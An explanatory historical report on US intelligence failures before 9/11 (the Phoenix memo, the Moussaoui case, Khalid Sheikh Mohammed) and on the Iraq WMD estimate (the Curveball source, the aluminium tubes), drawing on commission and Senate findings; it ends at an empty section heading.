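Bush told the Commission that he had read the article as history and had found the 70 investigations heartening. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the CIA had repeated what the FBI had told it about them, and nobody looked further. The attorney general, the head of the FBI and Clarke did not receive the president's edition. The next day they were among a larger group of officials who received a version with the same title. This second publication usually carried less detail to protect sources, and its editors left out the hijacking report, the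 surveillance in New York, the embassy call and the 70 investigations. The officials who could have acted inside the United States therefore had less information than the president. The Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed an attack at home again before 11 September.

### The Phoenix memo

Kenneth Williams, a counterterrorism agent in Phoenix, had noticed how many people of interest to the FBI in Arizona were studying aviation. One was an aeronautical engineering student whose wall had pictures of bin Laden and of Ibn Khattab, who commanded a group of Chechen rebels. In a memo dated 10 July, Williams suggested that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation colleges so that they could later work in the industry and attack it.

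In the Phoenix memo, Williams recommended that FBI headquarters compile a list of civil aviation schools and that field offices get to know the schools in their areas. He also recommended that headquarters ask the other intelligence agencies whether they had anything to support his theory, and that it seek authority to obtain visa information on foreigners coming to study at such schools. Williams told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that he knew of no planned attack. He marked the memo "routine" and expected a reply to take at least a couple of months.

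He addressed it to the heads of two headquarters units, several analysts and two agents in New York, but the FBI's computer system did not alert any of them. The request appeared only in the electronic in-tray of the person a clerk assigned it to, and the other addressees would have had to search for their own names to find it. The clerk assigned it to an analyst in the radical fundamentalist unit, who thought the memo belonged with the FBI's own bin Laden unit. An analyst there agreed to take it on, but she considered the evidence weak and wanted to do research before showing it to other agencies. On 7 August the first analyst closed the request, noting there would be no action for the time being. The second was busy with threats of imminent attack and did not get back to the memo before September. She could have passed it to the FBI's strategic analysts, but the only one assigned to bin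 Laden had moved to another job in early July.

An analyst in another field office received the memo by email and read it but did not reply. One of the New York agents read it and thought the theory was wrong but did not tell Williams.

The head of the radical fundamentalist unit did not see the memo before the attacks. The acting head of the bin Laden unit heard a short description of it. He told the inspector general that he had not seen a copy, but his analyst later recalled handing him one and watching him skim the summary. Nobody sent the memo to the CIA, the FAA or the FBI's Minneapolis office. Robert Mueller, Pickard's successor, read it only after the attacks. *FBI's Phoenix memo unmasked* (Behar, 2002) reported that Bush learned of its contents only in the spring of 2002.

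The 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot. Williams feared a bomb on board or a sabotaged aircraft, and had not predicted suicide pilots. Several of his subjects were studying engineering or maintenance, and a senior FBI official later told Congress that none of the people Williams had identified was connected to the attacks. A check on student visas would have missed Moussaoui, because French citizens could enter the United States for 90 days without a visa.

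The Commission thought the memo might have made the FBI take Moussaoui more seriously a month later. The memo also fitted a 1998 note in the FBI's files, in which an Oklahoma City agent recorded that the office's chief pilot had seen large numbers of Middle Eastern men learning to fly in the state. Moussaoui took his first American flying lessons in Oklahoma in 2001. But the analysts who read the memo knew that students from the Middle East had long come to American flight schools, which were cheaper and better than others. Together, the two documents would have shown a pattern without showing that it was sinister.

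### Moussaoui's laptop

On 15 August a manager at a flight academy near Minneapolis called the FBI about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui. He had about 50 hours' experience in light aircraft and no pilot's licence, yet he had paid more than $8,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator normally used by airline pilots. He told his instructors he only wanted to take off and land, and said he would love to fly a simulated trip from London to New York.

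"Henry", the agent who took the case, was a pilot and a former naval intelligence officer. He wanted to stop the lessons at once, so immigration agents arrested Moussaoui the next day for overstaying. They found that he had recently spent two months in Pakistan, and he could not convincingly explain the $32,000 in his bank account. Moussaoui refused to let anyone search his laptop. In a 26-page report, "Henry" wrote that the Minneapolis office believed Moussaoui was conspiring to commit a terrorist act and that his plan involved a 747.

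The FBI needed either a criminal warrant or a FISA warrant to search Moussaoui's laptop. Headquarters doubted there was enough evidence of a crime. It also warned that if Minneapolis sought a criminal warrant and was refused, the FISA court would suspect that a later FISA application was an attempt to get around the refusal. Coleen Rowley, the Minneapolis office's lawyer, gave the same advice. The prosecutor on duty the night of the arrest later told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that he had thought the evidence sufficient and would have sought a criminal warrant that evening if the FBI had wanted one.

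A FISA application had to tie Moussaoui to a foreign power. On 22 August the French authorities passed on a witness's account that he had recruited a man to fight in Chechnya, where the man worked for Ibn Khattab. "Martin", the supervisor at headquarters, answered that Minneapolis needed a "recognized" foreign power, meaning one the government had already named in an application to the court. As far as he knew, it had never named the Chechen rebels. This requirement came more from habit than from law. An FBI lawyer conceded afterwards that in theory the rebels could have qualified, although the FBI would still have had to show that Moussaoui was their agent. The Washington Times (2003) quoted Congress's Joint Inquiry as concluding that, because of this misunderstanding, the Minneapolis agents spent most of three weeks trying to link the Chechens to al-Qaeda.

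Lawyers at headquarters usually gave advice after a spoken briefing. "Martin" consulted four of them about Moussaoui, and at least two advised him without seeing the 26-page report. "Robin", the analyst working with him, came closer than anyone else to connecting two of the summer's leads. She searched the files for Ibn Khattab's name and found the Phoenix memo, which mentioned the picture of him on the student's wall. She printed the memo on 22 August but could not later remember reading it. The inspector general's chapter on the memo does not count her among the people at headquarters who had opened it and states that there were no others, which the record of her printing contradicts.

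One of those two lawyers, "Tim", said later that the memo would not have connected Moussaoui to a foreign power and might not have been enough for a warrant. But he said it would have offered a theory of the connection, and he would have taken the case in person to the Justice Department office that presented applications to the court. So the memo would probably have led to the Minneapolis request being reconsidered, with an uncertain result.

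The case did reach the director of the CIA. On 23 August Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", which covered the cash, the 747 and the simulated flight to New York. According to the 9/11 Commission, he saw no connection to al-Qaeda, regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. Neither Pickard nor Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, had heard of Moussaoui, and Pickard first learned of the arrest on 11 September. The information had passed from one agency to another and reached the official who had spent the summer warning of an attack, but it led to no action. Tenet needed a briefing that covered Moussaoui and the threat reports together.

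A Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the headquarters agent replied that this was not going to happen. The FBI's message of 4 September gave the CIA, the FAA and other agencies a weaker version of the case. It included the known facts but left out "Henry's" belief that Moussaoui meant to hijack an aircraft. It also included the FAA's comment that Middle Easterners often trained at American flight schools. "Henry" went to the local FAA office himself to supply the missing information, apparently without effect.

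After the attacks, two pieces of information arrived that, in the Commission's judgement, would each have ended the dispute over the warrant. One came from Britain. An FBI officer in London had delivered "Henry's" request by hand on 21 August, but British officials had many other terrorism inquiries and did not give it priority. They began collecting new intelligence on Moussaoui on 11 September. On 13 September they learned that he had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan, and they told the United States the same day. The British do not seem to have had this fact on file in August, so someone would have had to persuade them to collect new intelligence, not just to share their files with the FBI.

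The other information about Moussaoui came from Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian caught in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport, who recognised him from the Afghan camps. Ressam was cooperating with investigators by 2001, so the FBI was already talking to someone who could have identified Moussaoui. The CIA had used Ressam's statements to the FBI in the brief of 6 August.

A warrant might have taken the investigation further. Moussaoui had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, a central figure in the plot, and on 17 August he had told the agents about money from a friend in Germany whose surname he could not recall. The Commission thought that an all-out investigation could conceivably have found Binalshibh, but only with quick help from the German government, which might not have come. Connecting Moussaoui's case to the threat reports would have shown that a probable al-Qaeda recruit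 was learning to handle airliners in the United States during an alert, but it would not have identified the other hijackers or their targets. The Commission believed that publicity about the arrest might still have disrupted the plot, even if investigators had learned nothing more.

### The man called Mukhtar

The third lead lay entirely within the CIA. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks, was indicted in the United States in 1996 for his part in a Manila plot to blow up American airliners. The CIA regarded him as a freelance terrorist and did not know that he worked with bin Laden. It gave his case to a branch that helped catch fugitives, and no unit was responsible for analyzing new reports about him.

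In September 2000 a source described a man called Khalid al-Shaykh al-Ballushi as an important al-Qaeda lieutenant. "Al-Ballushi" means "from Baluchistan", where Khalid Sheikh Mohammed came from. The Bin Laden unit saw that the report might matter and asked for more information, but dropped the question when none arrived.

Three more pieces came in 2001:

- In April the CIA began analysing information about someone called Mukhtar. It did not know who he was, only that he associated with Abu Zubaydah, a lieutenant of bin Laden's, and seemed to be planning attacks.
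- On 12 June it circulated a report that a man called Khaled was recruiting people for bin Laden to travel abroad, including to the United States, where colleagues were waiting to meet them. Headquarters presumed that this was Mohammed, and in July the source picked out his photograph.
- On 28 August a cable told the Bin Laden unit that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar.

Nobody linked that cable to the reports from April. An officer who linked them would have seen that the unknown planner and the man sending recruits to the United States were the same person, that he worked for bin Laden, and that he had plotted against airliners before. That record, combined with the Moussaoui briefing Tenet had received five days earlier, might have made an attack using aircraft look like a serious possibility.

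Even combined, the reports would still have contained no date, target or hijacker's name. Investigators found the strongest link between the cases only after the attacks, when they learned that Mohammed had been in contact with a telephone that Binalshibh had used to call Moussaoui. Following that trail would also have required German help, with two weeks left before the attacks.

### Between foreign and domestic

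"John", the CIA official at FBI headquarters, told the 9/11 Commission that nobody had looked at the bigger picture. The division of work between agencies helps explain why. The CIA and the armed forces watched for threats to Americans overseas. The FBI and the other domestic agencies waited for signs of a threat from within, such as al-Qaeda members living quietly in the United States. The plot fitted neither description, because al-Qaeda was sending foreigners into the country to attack targets there.

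When a report named no location, officials generally assumed the attack would come abroad, where al-Qaeda had struck before. The agencies working abroad also had plans for responding to a vague warning, such as closing an embassy or moving a ship. The domestic agencies had no such plans, and nobody told them to make any. Rice and her deputy thought Clarke's interagency group was handling the connection between foreign and domestic threats. Clarke believed his group had alerted the domestic agencies. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what was necessary, which he later called a dangerous assumption.

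Since Pearl Harbor, US intelligence had developed a method of guarding against surprise attack: imagine how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would come first, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never applied this method to hijacked aircraft. Such a list would have included a suspected terrorist learning to fly a large jet, and a clerk or an analyst who had it could have seen that the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case matched it. Without the list, their readers had to work out for themselves why an aviation student might matter.

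In 1999 the FAA's intelligence analysts had already considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking, but thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

### The alert of December 1999

Twenty months earlier, information had moved much more freely. In December 1999 Jordanian authorities arrested 16 al-Qaeda members, two of them US citizens, who were planning bombings. Soon afterwards a Customs agent caught Ressam at the Canadian border with explosives. The FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing, sent out a good deal of information, and warnings reached local police departments and airport managers who had not seen such intelligence before. Senior officials and congressional leaders gave terrorism frequent attention. A Justice Department official told the department's Office of the Inspector General that the FISA process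 also sped up, with the court approving a significant number of warrants in less than a month.

The Commission gave several reasons for the difference. People were already nervous about the millennium and the computer failures they expected with it. Well-publicized arrests then made the danger concrete. Ressam's arrest made front pages and dominated television news for a week, and worried citizens swamped FBI offices with calls. Officials and the public had an actual person in mind when they looked out for terrorists, which the Commission thought mattered at least as much as the anxiety about computers.

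This account is plausible, but the alert is weaker evidence for sharing than it first appears. Ressam's arrest set off much of the flow of information rather than resulting from it. The flow also had gaps. In those same weeks, on 5 January 2000, a CIA officer held back the notice about Mihdhar's visa. The effort was also hard to sustain, and the head of the CIA's Bin Laden unit acknowledged that his overworked staff may have slackened after the millennium, just as the trail from Kuala Lumpur was going cold.

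In 2001 the warnings were again secret. Between May and September, front-page stories about terrorism were mostly about the trials of Ressam and the embassy bombers, whose plots were over. FBI field offices apparently saw nothing unusual, and headquarters did not press them. Moussaoui's arrest could have given the public another face to look for. He was in immigration detention while the FBI arranged to deport him to France, where it hoped the authorities would search his laptop.

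## Curveball and what was known about his reliability

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. Earlier estimates had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. The change came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer living in Germany whom American officials called Curveball. He said that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories on trailers, but no such factories existed.

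Unlike the most specific leads of summer 2001, which reached too few people, Curveball's reports reached senior policymakers and analysts across the government, but the warnings about him did not. When Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003, some CIA officers already suspected that Curveball was a fabricator. The WMD Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told Powell about these suspicions.

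### From Munich to the Security Council

Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007). Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and passed his answers to the DIA's human intelligence service. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, summarised his claims. He said that Iraq had built seven mobile production units, that three of them had begun making agent, and that he could name six places where they were kept. He also said he was present in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed 12 workers.

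Curveball spoke English and Arabic, the BND translated his answers into German, and DIA officers translated the German into English before American analysts read it. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*, which covered the Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004, put the number of reports at 112. The WMD Commission counted almost 100 between January 2000 and September 2001.

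People who had handled the reports later disagreed about what he had said. In December 2003 the DIA officer responsible for them told the Senate committee in writing that Curveball had never claimed his project was for producing biological agents. The DIA service corrected the statement a month later, and the officer said he had misread some of the reports. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz, writing for the Los Angeles Times, that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. Their statement is hard to reconcile with his account of the accident.

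The analysts' language grew firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm production and that the claim came from "a single source". In October 2001 WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In late September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The DIA had sent out most of Curveball's reports by September 2001, so he added little after that to justify the growing certainty.

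The October 2002 estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to "multiple" sources. There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other three had supplied one each. One of the three was already known to be a fabricator, and another took back his story in October 2003. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee's staff that without Curveball, analysts could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts suitable for it.

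Confidence in the germ factories also affected other judgements. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quoted an analyst who said much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons "was built on" confidence about its biological ones.

### Checking the story without checking the man

Validating a source has two parts. Analysts can judge whether his story is consistent and technically possible, and whether he could have known what he reports. Collectors have to find out whether he held the job he claims, why he is talking, and whether someone else controls him.

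The DIA service did not vet Curveball itself. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that it was only a "conduit" for the reports, and that if analysts believed the information, the source was validated. WINPAC's analysts had believed it since early 2000 because it was detailed, made technical sense and fitted earlier intelligence. These were reasonable tests of the story, but a chemical engineer could have invented an account of a mobile factory that passed them.

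The BND would not let the CIA or the DIA question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans. The Commission did not accept this as an excuse, since the CIA routinely assesses sources it cannot meet. After the war, investigators disproved much of his story by checking travel records and talking to his former supervisors in Baghdad. American officers could hardly have made these checks while Saddam Hussein was in power, but they could have told their readers that nobody had made them.

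The estimate instead described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

Analysts thought they had independent support for Curveball's reports. Satellite images showed buildings at the places he had named, and documents that UN inspectors found in the mid-1990s suggested that Iraq had considered mobile fermentation. But the images showed no sign of the mobile factories. At one site they showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers took. Two foreign intelligence services pointed this out in 2001. The analysts discounted it, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

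A December 2002 CIA memo also claimed that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design and that "it works". *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, had questioned this. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built a mock-up with the equipment and that apparently only drawings existed. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a factory was possible.

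### The doubts before the speech

| Date | Doubt | Who raised it | Who heard it before the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Curveball is badly hung over and speaks excellent English, although the BND has said he speaks none | A Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA | CIA officials and WINPAC's analysts, informally |
| Early 2001 | He is "out of control" and the BND cannot find him | The BND | CIA operations officers and WINPAC's Iraq analysts, but no analysts outside the CIA |
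| 2001 | A wall blocks the trailers' route at one site | Two foreign services | WINPAC's analysts |
| April 2002 | Some of his behaviour is typical of fabricators | Another foreign service receiving his reports | The CIA's biological weapons analysts |
| September or October 2002 | He has had a breakdown and may be a fabricator | A BND representative, by Tyler Drumheller's account | Drumheller and his staff; he says he also told WINPAC and the office of the CIA's head of operations |
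| 19 December 2002 | Nobody has vetted him, and the CIA should not rely on him | Margaret Henoch of the CIA's operations side | A WINPAC analyst and an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director |
| 27 January 2003 | The BND has been unable to verify his reports | The CIA's station in Germany | CIA headquarters |
| Late January 2003 | He may be a fabricator | Drumheller | McLaughlin, by Drumheller's account; McLaughlin does not remember it |
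| 4 February 2003 | The hangover, and German doubts about who he is | The specialist who met him in 2000 | The deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons |
| Night of 4 February 2003 | The German reporting "has problems" | Drumheller | Tenet, by Drumheller's account; Tenet denies it |

The specialist who met Curveball in May 2000 was the only American official to do so before the war. He went to test the story of the accident by looking for signs that Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive. He later argued about Curveball with the CIA's lead analyst on Iraq's biological weapons, who told a colleague on the task force that WINPAC had multiple sources and that the specialist had not seen all their reports. Without access to those reports, the specialist could not easily answer this claim or know how little they contained.

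In April 2002 the other foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe a significant part of what Curveball said, but was "not convinced" that he was wholly reliable. Officially, it and the BND continued to support his reporting.

That autumn the CIA's head of operations, James Pavitt, wanted access to Curveball. His office turned to Drumheller, the head of the European division, who took the BND's representative in Washington to lunch. By Drumheller's account, the German told him that Curveball was "crazy" and that a meeting would be a waste of time. The German also warned that his service would publicly deny this to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller passed the information on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the analysts had plenty of other evidence. The estimate went to press at about the same time.

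According to Tenet's memoir, as Prados recounts it, the BND representative was asked several years later and denied calling Curveball a fabricator. He said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Drumheller had said to expect a denial, so it does little to settle what the representative originally said. But even the milder warning contradicted the estimate's claim of several sources.

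### The meeting of 19 December

McLaughlin's executive assistant called a meeting to settle "precisely how we judge Curveball's reporting". Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, said at the meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. She cited the BND representative's remarks and the lack of access. She pointed out that Curveball's reporting had improved markedly over time, then declined once he had the German equivalent of a green card. She argued that the images of buildings showed only that he had been to those places.

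The WINPAC analyst replied that the reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. She questioned whether Henoch knew enough of the reporting to judge it. Both women described the exchange as fairly heated. The assistant, who regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, wrote in a memo that the agencies had found Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", while acknowledging that legitimate questions remained about his truthfulness. Further down, the assistant noted that the BND might be "downgrading its own evaluation".

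Henoch said that she and Drumheller then went to Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, who told her that judging Curveball was the analysts' job. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view. His position was therefore much the same as the DIA service's, although his own officers were saying that the analysts were wrong.

On 20 December the BND again refused access to Curveball but let the Americans use his information in public, provided they protected the source. Some people at the CIA took the permission as a sign that the Germans had confidence in him.

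### The week before the speech

Late in January Henoch received a draft of Powell's speech and "couldn't believe" that it used Curveball's information. Drumheller told the WMD Commission that he struck out the passages and went to see McLaughlin, who answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." Drumheller said he learned only then that Curveball was the main support for the biological weapons judgements.

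On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany advised headquarters to think very seriously before using unverified information on such an important subject. Henoch then drafted an email for McLaughlin's assistant, writing that the BND could not "vouch for the validity" of the reports and that Curveball might not have had direct access to what he described. On 3 February the assistant asked for another check on Curveball's whereabouts. The assistant's note mentioned the effort to vet the intelligence but was mainly about what might happen if Curveball talked to the press after the speech.

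The specialist who had met Curveball also saw the draft, and on 4 February he wrote to the deputy chief of the task force that the matter needed further inquiry before Curveball became the "backbone" of a major finding. In a reply that a senator released in 2004, the deputy chief wrote that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say", but that "in the interest of truth" they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. The Los Angeles Times found no evidence that anyone gave that warning.

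That night Tenet, who was in New York with Powell, telephoned Drumheller for a contact number at a foreign intelligence service other than the BND. He wanted that service's permission to use information from one of its sources. Drumheller recalled telling Tenet that the German reporting had problems. By his account, Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. The next day Powell told the Security Council about "biological weapons factories on wheels and on rails", citing an eyewitness whose account he said other sources had corroborated.

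The warnings about Curveball had become milder as people wrote them down and passed them up the CIA. Over lunch, he had been described as crazy and perhaps a fabricator. Henoch wrote in an email before the December meeting that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit". The assistant described him in the memo as a credible source about whom some questions remained. A senior manager who saw only the memo could have missed how strongly the European division objected.

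### What McLaughlin and Tenet said

Both men rejected Drumheller's account when the WMD Commission published its report in 2005. In a statement on 1 April, McLaughlin said that he had "absolutely no recall" of being told that Curveball might be a fabricator, that his calendar showed no such meeting, and that nobody had sent him that view in writing. He remembered hearing that the information was sound. Officers had told him about the many technical reports, a laboratory's finding that the designs would work, and a 2001 conference at which American officials and three foreign services judged the reporting credible.

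The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence* reported that Tenet issued a seven-page denial. His "strong recollection" was that he had not spoken to the division chief around midnight. He told the Commission that he had called early in the evening, only to get the telephone number, and that he first heard of concerns about Curveball well after the main fighting in Iraq had ended.

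McLaughlin's best argument is procedural: if the German had called Curveball a possible fabricator, Drumheller should have issued a formal notice at once and the CIA should have withdrawn some or all of the reports. Everyone would then have seen the problem, perhaps before the estimate appeared. McLaughlin also listed later occasions when nobody objected, including one in the spring of 2003, when officials showed Curveball photographs of trailers found in Iraq.

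The operations officers left too much to conversations and internal emails. But they did voice their doubts, including when Henoch objected at a meeting that McLaughlin's own assistant had called. Henoch and Pavitt both recalled Drumheller telling them that he had raised the matter with McLaughlin. Another officer recalled emailing a summary of Drumheller's concerns to one of McLaughlin's aides. Prados finds the two men's statements difficult to reconcile with the other evidence. The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard them in full. In Tenet's case, it had one man's word against another's. Dawn's *CIA begins fresh probe over Iraq* (2005) reported that the CIA's new director, Porter Goss, had ordered an internal review of why the doubts went no further.

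### Analysts who had the warnings

Few people knew both how weak a source Curveball was and how much depended on him. Drumheller knew about the doubts but did not learn how important the reports were until late January. Pavitt knew that Curveball was difficult to handle but did not recall realising in December that he was so central. Pavitt's deputy, Stephen Kappes, learned that only after the war. The State Department's biological weapons analyst knew that the estimate relied heavily on Curveball but had not heard that he might have a drinking problem.

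Stovepiping can explain what the State Department's analyst and Powell did not know, but it cannot explain WINPAC's confidence in Curveball. WINPAC's analysts knew how much depended on him, and they had heard about the hangover, his disappearance, the wall and the foreign service's suspicions. The lead analyst was on good terms with the operations officers and saw some of their cables. After the December meeting, WINPAC also had Henoch's objections, but it still stood by Curveball.

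Past experience helps explain why analysts believed Curveball's story. In the early 1990s the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's programme. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made more than 30,000 litres of biological agent and filled bombs and missile warheads with it. Analysts had learned to treat missing evidence as a sign of Iraqi concealment. One CIA memo said that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile units were "well hidden". A State Department analyst told Senate committee staff that specialists already expected countries to move from big fixed plants to small mobile ones, which gave them "a built-in bias" in favour of the story.

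The early warnings were ambiguous. The WMD Commission acknowledged that they suggested Curveball was unstable more than dishonest, and a drinker may still have worked in a weapons plant. But it thought the analysts should have been more sceptical and told their readers why. It also doubted that the agencies, even without the warnings, should have based such a broad conclusion almost entirely on one man they could not meet.

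Sharing the doubts about Curveball more widely within the CIA would probably have changed little at WINPAC, where analysts had believed him since 2000 and had a stake in his being right. Telling Powell about the doubts might have changed his speech, because he and his staff had no such stake and spent several days removing claims that looked doubtful.

### The fabricator still in use

One of the sources who supposedly supported Curveball's account came to the DIA in February 2002 through the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. He reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories for biological weapons research. His DIA debriefer suspected that he had been coached and was embellishing. The report sent to other agencies left out these suspicions. It described him as "considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a polygraph.

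The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice. In July, analysts still used his information in new assessments. They then used it in the October estimate, and from there it went into Powell's speech.

The DIA service had sent out the notice without withdrawing the original report or attaching the warning to it. An analyst who found the report in a database saw no warning, and had to remember that a notice existed and that it concerned this source. Reports did not always make the source's identity obvious, but that excuse is weaker for the October estimate, which gave his name and his connection to the INC.

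A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice on the INC source attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February about Powell's speech, and so had a last chance to catch the mistake. He told the WMD Commission that he said nothing because he did not realise the passage came from that source. WINPAC knew of the doubts about Curveball and argued them away, but nobody seems to have defended the INC source, so a warning attached to his report might well have kept it out of the estimate.

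### The rest of the biological case

Some errors in the estimate's biological section did not come from Curveball. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported the Senate committee's finding that the main weapons judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. The committee's conclusions, as reproduced by OnTheIssues, include two examples. The estimate's summary gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, a judgement the evidence did not support. It also called genetically engineered germ weapons probable, which overstated both the reports and the analysts' own views.

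On smallpox, the main text warned that "credible evidence is limited". The officials in charge left those words out of the summary, partly for lack of space. A State Department analyst said anyone who read only the summary would "absolutely" have been misled, at a time when Americans were debating whether to vaccinate the public.

The estimate also treated building work at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant near Baghdad as a possible sign of weapons work. The government had learned by 1999 that Iraq had suffered an outbreak of the disease, which gave Iraq an ordinary reason to reopen the plant, but the estimate did not mention this.

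### After the invasion

In April and May 2003, coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq. The CIA and DIA published a paper in May describing them as probable mobile germ factories, and Curveball said he recognised components when shown photographs. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen. It found no mobile units for producing biological weapons. Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and the group found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996.

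WINPAC analysts who went to Iraq in the summer of 2003 investigated Curveball's background. The supposed designers of the mobile factories had never heard of him. His supervisors said his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began there. His family said he had been abroad at the time of the 1998 accident, and travel records confirmed it. By the end of October the investigators considered his reporting "all false", but other analysts and the CIA's managers continued to defend it.

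One of the doubters returned to Washington and argued that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves", and WINPAC later asked him to leave. WINPAC also told a second analyst to leave after he pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. The CIA's inspector general gave three reasons for the delay in correcting the record: senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish, the CIA was still seeking access to Curveball, and WINPAC's analysts disagreed among themselves.

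In *You Can't Handle the Truth*, Cirincione (2005) considered the treatment of the two analysts the most damaging evidence against the WMD Commission's finding that political pressure had not changed any analyst's judgement. He wrote that both had questioned Curveball, but according to the Commission, the second had questioned the chemical weapons assessment. Their removal shows that managers were punishing dissent when the evidence against Curveball was already strong, but it came after the invasion, so it cannot show that pressure shaped the 2002 estimate.

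Cirincione also asked why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates before 2002. For biological weapons, part of the answer is that the assessments had been growing more alarming since Curveball's first reports in 2000. But the wording changed from "could have" to "has" only in the 2002 estimate, so the earlier trend doesn't fully answer his question.

The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004. Its officers showed him images of the site with the six-foot wall, and he could not or would not explain how trailers had passed through it. In May the CIA and DIA withdrew all his reports. Ten months later, WINPAC had still not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme.

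In 2007 CBS News identified Curveball as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. In February 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made up the mobile factories to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. The CIA had found no evidence that the INC or anyone else directed him, and thought he had lied to win permanent asylum. His reporting declined after he gained residence in Germany, which fits the CIA's explanation better, though he may have had both motives.

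## The aluminium tubes and the tanker trucks

Before the war the CIA could not question Curveball, but it had samples of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies concluded from the tubes that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They also concluded from satellite images of tanker trucks that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. Both conclusions went into the October 2002 estimate, and both were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had most probably wanted the tubes for artillery rockets, and it found ordinary explanations for the trucks' movements.

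The fullest public accounts of these mistakes are the Senate committee's July 2004 report and the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq. They agree on the main points, but the Arms Control Association observed that the Commission largely re-examined what the committee had already covered, so they are not independent checks.

### Rotor or rocket

In March 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was seeking tubes 81 millimetres (just over three inches) in diameter, made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. The agencies obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. According to a National Review account of the CIA's side, the Iraqi agent said the tubes were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying them for any purpose, so the agent had a reason to lie whatever they were for.

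A gas centrifuge separates the uranium needed for a bomb from the slightly heavier kind that makes up most of the natural metal. Uranium gas goes into a cylinder called a rotor, which spins tens of thousands of times a minute. The heavier gas drifts towards the wall, and the machine draws off the lighter gas from nearer the middle. Each machine separates only a little of the uranium, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of them. The rotor must be wide enough for the gas to flow properly, and its wall should be thin, light and strong.

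An artillery rocket needs a tube strong enough to hold burning propellant and uniform enough for the rocket to fly straight. Iraq already made such a rocket, the Nasser 81, copied from the Italian Medusa air-to-ground rocket. In 1996 Iraq told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that the Nasser 81 used 7075-T6 aluminium. The WMD Commission found that the tubes Iraq was seeking in 2001 had exactly the same dimensions as the Nasser 81's tubes, including wall thickness.

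The quantity also suggested that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq wanted enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department calculated that 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size could make enough material for one bomb a year, and noted that no country pursuing a bomb had ever run close to 100,000. One bomb would take so many machines because a rotor this narrow would do only a quarter or a fifth of the work of the prototype Iraq had built before the 1991 war.

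### The agencies take sides

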